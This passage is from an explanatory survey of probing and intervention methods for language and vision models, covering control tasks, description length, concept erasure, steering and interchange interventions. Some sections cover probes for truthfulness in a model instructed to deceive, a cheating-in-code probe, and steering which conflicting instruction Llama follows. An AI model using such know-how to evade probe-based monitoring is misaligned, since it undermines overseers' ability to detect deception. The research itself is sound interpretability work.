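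The four probes are practically tied on the real tags, but the large MLP beats the unrestricted linear probe by more than 20 points on the random tags. The MLP's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since the same probe gets 92.8% on random tags, which have nothing to do with grammar. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, though much less than the MLP.

Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the MLP's accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 12.2 points on the random ones. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also improved selectivity for some settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Only interventions can show whether a constrained probe also finds a direction that matters for the model's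 output.

Hewitt and Liang found a trade-off between accuracy and selectivity on a harder task, in which probes had to find the word that each word depends on. In the control task, each distinct word always attached either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix, was more selective (6.6 points) but only 89.0% accurate. The MLP may have been more accurate because some of the information about syntax is in a form that the bilinear probe can't extract, as the colours in Othello were. The extra accuracy could also come from the MLP's greater ability to learn the task.

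Low selectivity shows that a probe could have relied on memorised words, but not that it did. The large MLP may well have used the same grammatical information as the linear probe. The best sign that it behaved differently is that it often labelled singular names ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", which the linear probe did far less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that ELMo doesn't represent there.

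A control task should match the shortcut that a researcher suspects, which varies by task. For parts of speech, it is the identity of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will have the intended effect elsewhere. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control task therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can score higher on the real labels only by distinguishing successful from failed copies at the same position. Against this control, all 50 of the main probes had positive selectivity, measured as a difference in AUROC, with averages of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen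 2.5 7B.

### Untrained networks

Another way to test what a probe contributes is to run it on an untrained copy of the network, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. Zhang and Bowman showed that this baseline can be surprisingly strong.

Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM. A linear probe on the output got 96.3% of the parts of speech right, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6% on its second. By accuracy alone, training the second layer seems to have added almost nothing, but that layer's selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM.

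Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the scores on the random tags, which are 75.7% for the untrained network, 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second. Word identity is thus hardest to read from the second layer, but the real tags are about as easy to predict there as anywhere else. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity and more on something ELMo computed from the context. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because almost all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task.

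It makes sense to report both baselines because they measure different things. An untrained network shows how much a probe can get from the input and the network's design, while a control task shows how much a probe can memorise from the trained model's activations.

### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the size of the probe by hand to get a clear contrast with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. This measure, the description length, is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels.

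A good probe makes the message shorter. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, then an efficient code for that label takes −log₂ p bits. A correct label with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with 0.95 costs 0.07 bits, and one with 0.05 costs 4.3 bits. But the receiver can only decode the message with the same probe, so the cost of the probe has to be part of the total. Online coding includes this cost without sending any weights:

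1. The sender and the receiver agree on the type of probe, its starting weights and the training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on this block. They started from the same weights, so they end up with identical probes.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
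5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

If the first block has t₁ labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

In practice, the researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portion that follows each one, without sending anything. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time.

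Take 16 words that are each singular or plural, and compare the real labels with random ones. The sender transmits them in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

| Block | Probe trained on | Real labels: probability | Bits | Random labels: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–2 | nothing | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
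| Labels 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Labels 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Labels 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 3.8 | | 9.5 |

Without a probe, encoding the 16 labels would take 16 bits. With a cut-off at 0.5, both probes classify the last eight words perfectly, but their description lengths differ by a factor of 2.5 because the probe for the real labels reached confident predictions after fewer examples.

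Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo and to the control task of Hewitt and Liang, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The description lengths are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
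| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the first LSTM layer, the accuracies on real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags still take nearly twice as many bits. The probe is more accurate on them because a random tag depends only on the word, which the word vector identifies, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, about which the word vector contains nothing. Voita and Titov treat this result as an error of accuracy as a measure, but accuracy correctly shows which labels the probe predicts better in the end. Description length also reflects how hard it was for the probe to reach that accuracy.

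Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was higher on the first LSTM layer than on the second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another seed it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%). Ranking the layers by description length gave the same order for all five seeds, and the description lengths changed little across ten probe sizes.

A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that don't save more bits than they use. It gave similar results. On the first LSTM layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The probe needs fewer units for the real tags because a simple rule can predict them, while predicting the random tags is closer to memorizing a list.

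Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first LSTM layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. For phrase type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, the description length rose from 570 to 1,081 kilobits.

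These numbers are comparable only when the dataset, division into blocks and training procedure are the same. A short description length does not rule out confounds. A probe that detects the source of a problem instead of the type of reasoning would also have a short description length if the source predicts the labels, because it would learn them from very few examples.

### The case for the most accurate probe

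All of these proposals treat a probe's power as a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should simply use the most accurate probe they can train. They start from the idea that probing is meant to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. Information theory has a standard measure for this, called mutual information. If T is the property and R the activation, it is

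I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows the activation. A real probe can do no better than this observer, so its average loss in bits is at least H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the property. A better probe gives a higher bound, which is closer to the true value, so deliberately choosing a weaker probe makes the estimate worse.

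On this view, a probe can learn to predict a property only if the activations contain the information, so it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Its best solution is a lookup table, so preferring high selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language includes knowing many individual words.

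*Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds a related objection. Its probe, a trained prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags, and the paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible for such a score. The labels were chosen at random, but each is determined by the word's identity, which is in the activations.

The most striking part of the argument by Pimentel and colleagues concerns the text. A language model computes its activations from the sentence and nothing else. By a theorem known as the data-processing inequality, no computation on the sentence S can increase the information about T:

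I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely, each sentence can in principle be reconstructed from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence itself, so perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. The same is true of an untrained network, provided that it also produces different activations for every sentence.

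Pimentel and colleagues tested how much information BERT's activations add to fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. They trained 50 MLPs of different sizes for each case and kept the best. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector, and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation, so BERT added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For the type of link between a word and the word it depends on, BERT added 12.2% in English and less in the other ten languages.

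In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. In theory this can't happen, since BERT's activation identifies the word and so contains everything in the fastText vector. With limited training data, the probes evidently failed to extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easy it is to extract information, which their measure leaves out.

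### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had published a definition of this kind a few weeks earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader with ordinary computing power. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without adding any information in the standard sense.

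To measure this, Xu and colleagues choose a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it has the activation. H_V(T) is the lowest loss without the activation. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical property with a fixed amount of noise, it corresponds to R², the share of the property's variance that a linear regression explains.

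In the Othello network, the amount of usable information depends on V. Consider a disc that is equally likely to be black or white, whoever's turn it is, and suppose that the activation encodes "mine or yours" and "whose turn" along two separate directions. Linear probes can then extract 1 bit about "mine or yours" and 0 bits about the colour, while MLPs can extract 1 bit about each. More computation can increase the information that probes in V can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information more usable without creating any.

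This reply leaves the mathematics of Pimentel and colleagues intact but changes what a probe is supposed to measure. Whether the activations determine a sentence's syntax is not a very interesting question about a model, since the text determines it just as well. The model's layers change the form of the information, as Alain and Bengio found with their image classifiers, and only a limited probe can detect such a change.

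The choice of V still needs a justification. One argument for linear probes is that the layers of a Transformer begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, so later layers can easily pick up whatever is linearly decodable. But they can also combine these sums in nonlinear ways, so information that only an MLP probe can read may still be available to the model. It is best to state the type of probe as part of the result, as in "linearly decodable at layer 6", because "encoded at layer 6" is imprecise.

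V-information assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in V, whereas description length also reflects how hard it is to find that predictor from examples. Two properties can therefore have the same V-information but very different description lengths.

### When a linear probe succeeds on random features

The case for linear probes so far is that they can do little by themselves. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that we can't rely on this when the activations have many coordinates.

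With enough random units, a linear probe will succeed on a network that has learned nothing. If a network has random weights and its input depends on a number z, each unit outputs some arbitrary curve as z varies. A single curve is unlikely to resemble z, but a weighted sum of many different curves can approximate almost any smooth function of z, including z itself. The probe learns the weights of this sum from its labels. A wider network provides more curves, which improves the approximation.

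Kutluozen and colleagues propose to run the prediction in reverse as well. The usual forward R² is the share of the property's variance that a linear regression explains from the activations. The reverse R² is the share of the *activations'* variance that a linear regression explains from the property:

R²_rev = 1 − (variance of the activations left unexplained) / (total variance of the activations)

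A linear probe can decode a property perfectly even when that property explains little of the activation's variance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z and 3w, where z and w are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The probe can read z directly from the first coordinate, so the forward R² is 1. But 3w has a variance of 9, so z explains only 1/(1 + 9) of the total variance, and the reverse R² is 0.1.

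In a simulation, the researchers passed two numbers between −1 and 1 through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then through a small network. They left one version of the network with its random weights and trained another, with a penalty on large weights, so that a linear readout would return the two numbers. At a width of about 100 units, the random network's forward R² reached nearly 1 and equalled the trained network's. The random network's reverse R² levelled off near 0.2, while the trained network's was 0.9935 at a width of 1,024.

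This difference depends on the penalty on large weights, not just on training. Without the penalty, the trained network's reverse R² at that width was 0.7841, although its forward R² was still 1.000. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights. The penalty discourages large weights, so the network gives the two numbers a larger share of its variance.

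The pretrained models in the study are all vision models, so its results don't directly carry over to language models. The researchers trained linear probes on DINOv3-B/16, using generated scenes with people and animals, to predict 12 numbers that describe where the figures stand. The average forward R² was 0.88, while the reverse R² was only 0.18. A randomly initialised copy had a forward R² of 0.33 and a reverse R² of 0.02. Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the copy's forward R² to 0.66, so the strength of an untrained baseline can depend heavily on how the probe is trained.

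Twelve numbers can't explain all the variance of a 768-dimensional activation unless that variance lies in at most 12 directions, so a reverse R² of 0.18 is better than it looks. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the reverse R² by its maximum possible value, which is the share of variance in the 12 directions that vary most. In one of the two visual styles they tested, DINOv3 reached 35% of this maximum and the random copy reached 5%. The positions are therefore much more prominent in the pretrained model's activations than expected by chance, but they don't dominate them.

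The reverse test can mislead too. On two other sets of images, the pretrained model predicted the properties better than its random copy but had a lower reverse R². The random copy's activations varied in only a few directions, which made a high reverse R² easier to reach. The test also undervalues properties that the model encodes along a curve or in directions with little variance. A language model's activation at "cabinet" has to reflect the word itself, its context and the likely continuations, so the grammatical number of "keys" would probably explain very little of the activation's variance, even if the model relied on that number to choose "are".

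## Testing whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. Control tasks and untrained networks can't show this.

### Information that the task doesn't require

A network can retain information that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a dataset for this task, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained MLP probes to predict the tense of other sentences from each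 network's sentence vectors.

For an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Chance is 50%. The results were similar with only singular subjects (78.8% against 79.5%) or only singular objects (75.5% against 76.1%). The probes couldn't succeed by memorising words, because the words that determined the labels never occurred in both the training and the test data.

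Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and her co-authors trained on all of MultiNLI but started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and accuracy was still similar whether the task could involve tense (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

The past-tense data may have contained some other tenses, since the rule for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. An experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the task. Probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which may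 have less room for irrelevant information.

A probe can therefore be equally accurate whether or not the task requires the property. But the experiment doesn't show that the networks ignore tense. A network trained only on the past tense might still react arbitrarily to a present-tense verb, because nothing in its training discouraged this.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why more probing can't establish whether a model uses the information. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. Those activations may cause the refusal, or something else encoded in an earlier layer may affect both. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to replace the activations and let the rest of the computation run.

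### Correcting an activation with a probe

One of the first such experiments used the probe itself to make the change. Giulianelli and colleagues had found that probes on the upper layer of their LSTM predicted the number of the verb with about 90% accuracy when the LSTM went on to choose the right verb form, but only 62% when it chose the wrong one. The difference already appeared at the subject, before the LSTM had read any attractor. They therefore intervened there:

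1. The LSTM reads the sentence up to the subject and stops.
2. A probe predicts from the LSTM's current state whether the verb will be singular or plural.
3. The researchers compare this prediction with the correct label and compute the gradient of the error, which shows how the error would change if each coordinate of the state changed slightly.
4. They move the state against the gradient, with a step size of 0.5.
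5. The LSTM reads the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

For a logistic regression probe with weights w, the new activation is

h′ = h + 0.5 (y − p) w

where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "plural". If the subject is plural and the probe gives this a probability of 0.3, the activation moves by 0.35w. If the probe already gives it 0.99, the activation hardly moves.

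The correction raised the LSTM's accuracy on a set of difficult agreement sentences from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of these sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for instance, the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the correction it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. The probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb barely changed.

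The higher accuracy shows that the directions found by the probes affect the choice of verb. It isn't evidence of a better language model, because the researchers supplied the correct number themselves. The correction eliminated only a third of the errors on the original sentences and a sixth of those on the nonsense sentences. The step may have been too small, or the LSTM may also encode number in ways these probes didn't capture.

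### Erasing a property

A researcher can also remove a property from a model's activations and see what the model can no longer do, on the assumption that removing a property the model needs will change its behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. They found that a model may hardly need a property even when probes predict it accurately.

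The difficulty is to remove one property and nothing else. A common method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

It then trains a new probe on the edited activations and repeats the procedure until no linear probe does better than guessing.

The activation (y + n, n) from the comparison of linear probes, in which only y depends on number, shows why one round may not be enough. Logistic regression has the weights w = (1, −1). Removing the component along w leaves y/2 + n in both coordinates, from which a second probe can still partly predict the number. Removing the second probe's direction leaves (0, 0), which eliminates both the number and n, and n might have been something else that the model needs.

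LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues presented in *LEACE* (2023), is more economical. For a property with two values, its edit is

h′ = h − [v · (h − μ) / (v · c)] c

where μ is the average activation, v contains the weights of a linear regression that predicts the label, and c contains the covariance of each coordinate with the label. LEACE thus measures the property along v but subtracts it along c, the direction in which the two class averages differ. In the example, v = (1, −1) and c = (1, 0), so the edited activation is (n, n). This removes the number completely and keeps n.

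After this edit, both classes have the same average activation, and no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than one that always makes the same prediction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this condition linear guardedness and notes that LEACE achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. A variant for labelled data uses a regression to predict the activations from the labels, then subtracts the predictions from the activations. Sahoo and colleagues did nearly the same with their format features.

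Even when a representation is linearly guarded, a linear probe's AUROC can differ from 0.5, because AUROC depends on the ranking of the scores, not their averages. For example, if three singular examples all score 0 and three plural ones score −1, −1 and 2, the averages are equal but the AUROC for "plural" is 1/3. An MLP probe may also recover the property.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, R-LACE, which trains a linear classifier to recover the property and a linear edit to prevent that recovery. Any change to the activations can impair the model's performance, so a useful control is to remove the same number of random directions.

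### Adding a direction

Erasing tests whether the model needs the information. Adding a direction, often called steering, tests whether the information is enough to change the output. While the model generates its answer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the strength.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used this method to study conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that demands JSON and a user who asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. The researchers trained three linear probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow.

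At its best layer, the difference of class means reached an accuracy of 0.81, averaged over the two outcomes, and logistic regression reached 0.92. The third probe, which corrected the difference of means for how the coordinates vary together, reached 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the prompts and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 0.80. The difference of means therefore adds almost nothing to this baseline, but the other two probes clearly improve on it.

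The three probes had very different directions. Averaged over the layers, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.02 between the difference of means and its corrected version, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the corrected version and logistic regression. Random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions average about 0.01, so the last pair is related, but the two directions are still about 73 degrees apart.

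Two probes can point in such different directions without either being wrong. If we shrink the second coordinate of the earlier activation (y + n, n) to n/20, the class averages still differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Logistic regression has to multiply the second coordinate by −20 to cancel n, so it points along (1, −20). Both probes predict the number, yet their cosine similarity is only 0.05. The difference matters for steering because changing a singular into a plural changes only the first coordinate, while adding (1, −20) mostly changes the second, which contains no information about number.

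Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama on four of the conflicts, at layer 12. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its usable answers. Adding the average of four logistic regression directions, each trained on one conflict, raised this to 53.0% at α = 7. At α = 5, the average direction reached 39.5%, while the four directions used individually reached 11% to 26%.

The corrected difference of means separated the two outcomes best at this layer, but steering with it reached only 15.6% and led to refusals and repetition. The comparison left out the uncorrected difference of means, so it doesn't show whether that direction, the simplest one, would have steered better.

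Counting only usable answers was important because the automatic checker could classify repetition loops as following the system prompt. In one setting, it classified 27.6% of all answers that way, although 98.3% were repetition loops. Even with the best direction, two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order hardly improved. The results show that adding this direction can change which instruction Llama follows, but they don't show that Llama relies on the direction without steering.

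### Exchanging one coordinate between two inputs

With steering, the researcher has to choose α, and a large α can produce activations that the model would never compute. An interchange intervention instead copies a value from another input. For a direction v of length 1, a base input and a source input, the edit is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The activation keeps everything from the base input except its coordinate along v, which it gets from the source.

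In the workshop paper *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) applied this to birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. Suppose the base prompt names someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt names someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses v to represent the birth year, the exchange should make it predict "8" instead of "2" as the next digit. The researchers averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, and squared the distance between this average and the source's decade digit. The intervention loss is the mean of these squared distances.

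They compared three directions. The first came from an ordinary linear regression that predicts the birth year, and the second from ridge regression. The third came from distributed alignment search, which adjusts v until the exchanges produce the right decades, rather than trying to predict the birth year from the activations. The probe loss is the average squared error in predicting the year, scaled so that always guessing the average would give 1.

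| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction fitted to interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Fitted to interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Intervening with the most accurate probe had no effect. The loss was 13.7 with or without the intervention, a typical error of 3.7 decades. Ridge regression reduced the error to 2.7 decades and the direction fitted to interventions reduced it to 2.5, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

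### Why regularisation matters

The explanation lies in how regression distributes its weights. Principal component analysis describes the activations by directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated with each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, a regression can find the weight for each direction separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one such direction, and fⱼ its target value, here the birth year. Both have an average of zero. The regression chooses the weight w that minimises

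Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼ fⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

If a direction is unrelated to the target, its true covariance with the target is zero, but the covariance in a finite sample will differ slightly from zero by chance. The typical size of this difference is σ_z σ_f / √n, where n is the sample size and σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate along the direction and of the target. Without a penalty, the typical weight on the direction is therefore σ_f / (σ_z √n), which is larger when the activations vary less along the direction.

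With 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1, compare an irrelevant direction that has a standard deviation of 0.01 with an informative one that has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target:

| Direction | Covariance with the target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.0001 (by chance) | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| Informative | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

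Without the penalty, the irrelevant direction gets more than four times the weight of the informative one. With the penalty, λ/n is 1.25, which is far larger than the irrelevant direction's variance of 0.0001 but smaller than the informative direction's variance of 4.

The large weight barely harms the predictions, because it multiplies a coordinate that hardly varies. The irrelevant direction typically changes the predicted value by 0.011 and the informative one by 0.5. But the weight ruins the intervention, because the probe's direction now points mostly along the irrelevant coordinate and an exchange transfers only about 5% of the difference in the informative one. With thousands of irrelevant directions, an exchange would transfer far less.

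In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Together, 4,000 irrelevant directions could fit about half of the target's variance in a sample of 8,000 by chance alone. Consistent with this, when Emneby and colleagues held out 20% of the data, ordinary regression's loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while ridge regression's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In this case, testing on held-out data would have been enough to favour ridge regression.

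In the second experiment, on a small Transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, accurate prediction by a probe was not enough to show that the model used the information. Ordinary regression predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than ridge regression, but exchanging values along the directions it found had practically no effect on the model's output. When the probe was trained on every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of its squared weight. Variance that small may be only rounding error, so the experiment is a good warning about unregularised regression but perhaps not a typical case of unused information.

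Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the intervention loss. They chose it using the same data they used for evaluation, so their result for ridge regression is slightly optimistic. But trying about a dozen values of λ is unlikely to explain why the loss fell by half. The derivation applies only to regression on numerical targets, while most probes use logistic regression. It also doesn't prove that ridge regression finds the directions a model uses. In Llama, too strong a penalty made the interventions less effective.

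### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

Even if a probe's direction affects the output, some parts of it may matter much more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of factual statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum

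h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength in the current text. For most of the 16,384 features, fᵢ is zero.

The researchers ranked the features by how closely dᵢ aligned with the probe's weights, and again by the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the balance between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

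They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the probe's score on these texts | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
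| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe affected the probe's score more than those high in both rankings did, but changed only half as many answers. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False". In a separate run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features therefore seem to push the model towards "True", and removing them does not make it more honest.

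The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect the output. The most effective set of 16 features was also chosen using only the probe and the strengths of the features, with no information about the output. The method that failed ranked features by their alignment with the probe and ignored how active they were. Similarly, in the birth-year study, a large weight on a coordinate that hardly varied had little effect.

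Which features appear important can also depend on the regularisation penalty. On the same task, Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes with different penalties, all with a training accuracy of at least 98%. Of the 30 most heavily weighted features, the probe with the weakest penalty shared about 23 with the unregularised probe, one with a stronger penalty shared 18, and the one with the strongest shared only 4. It therefore makes little sense to ask which features a logistic regression probe relies on without stating the penalty.

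Splitting a probe into features works only if the autoencoder captures the information that the probe uses. For a probe that detects a kind of cheating in code, the autoencoder's approximation preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features then had almost no effect on the probe's predictions from the original activations.

### What interventions can miss

Erasure often removes more than the intended property. Suppose most plural subjects in a dataset refer to people. The average activations for singular and plural subjects then differ in whatever encodes "person" as well as in number, so erasing number also removes some information about people, and this loss may make the model worse. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant of LEACE called SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. SPLINCE only protects information the researcher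 thought of in advance.

Ravichander and colleagues therefore consider a negative result more informative. A drop in performance may have a cause other than the loss of the property, but a model that performs equally well without the property doesn't need it. This holds only if the erasure is complete. A model may still recover a property that is no longer linearly decodable, and erasing number at "cabinet" leaves it intact at "keys", where self-attention can retrieve it. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties by training a network against a classifier, but did not fully succeed.

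Edits can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Emneby and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Makelov and colleagues warn that such edits can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. An exchange reduces this risk because the copied value comes from a real input. The resulting combination of values can still be unusual, for example if the new value for birth year doesn't fit what the other coordinates encode about the person.

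Even a clean intervention supports only a limited claim. As Joshi and colleagues point out, if changing some activations makes a model refuse more often, the result holds only for the prompts and changes tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

Finally, activations can affect the output even when a probe finds little in them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, to count between one and ten objects. The model bases its answer on an extra token, called CLS, which collects information from the patches. They used activation patching, which copies an entire activation, rather than a single coordinate, from one input to another. One image contained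 objects A and B, and the other contained only A.

In the middle layers, copying the activation of A from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both images contained A, so the activation must have contained information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes on object patches predicted the total count poorly in these layers and exceeded 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where copying the activations no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token exceeded 90% in the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

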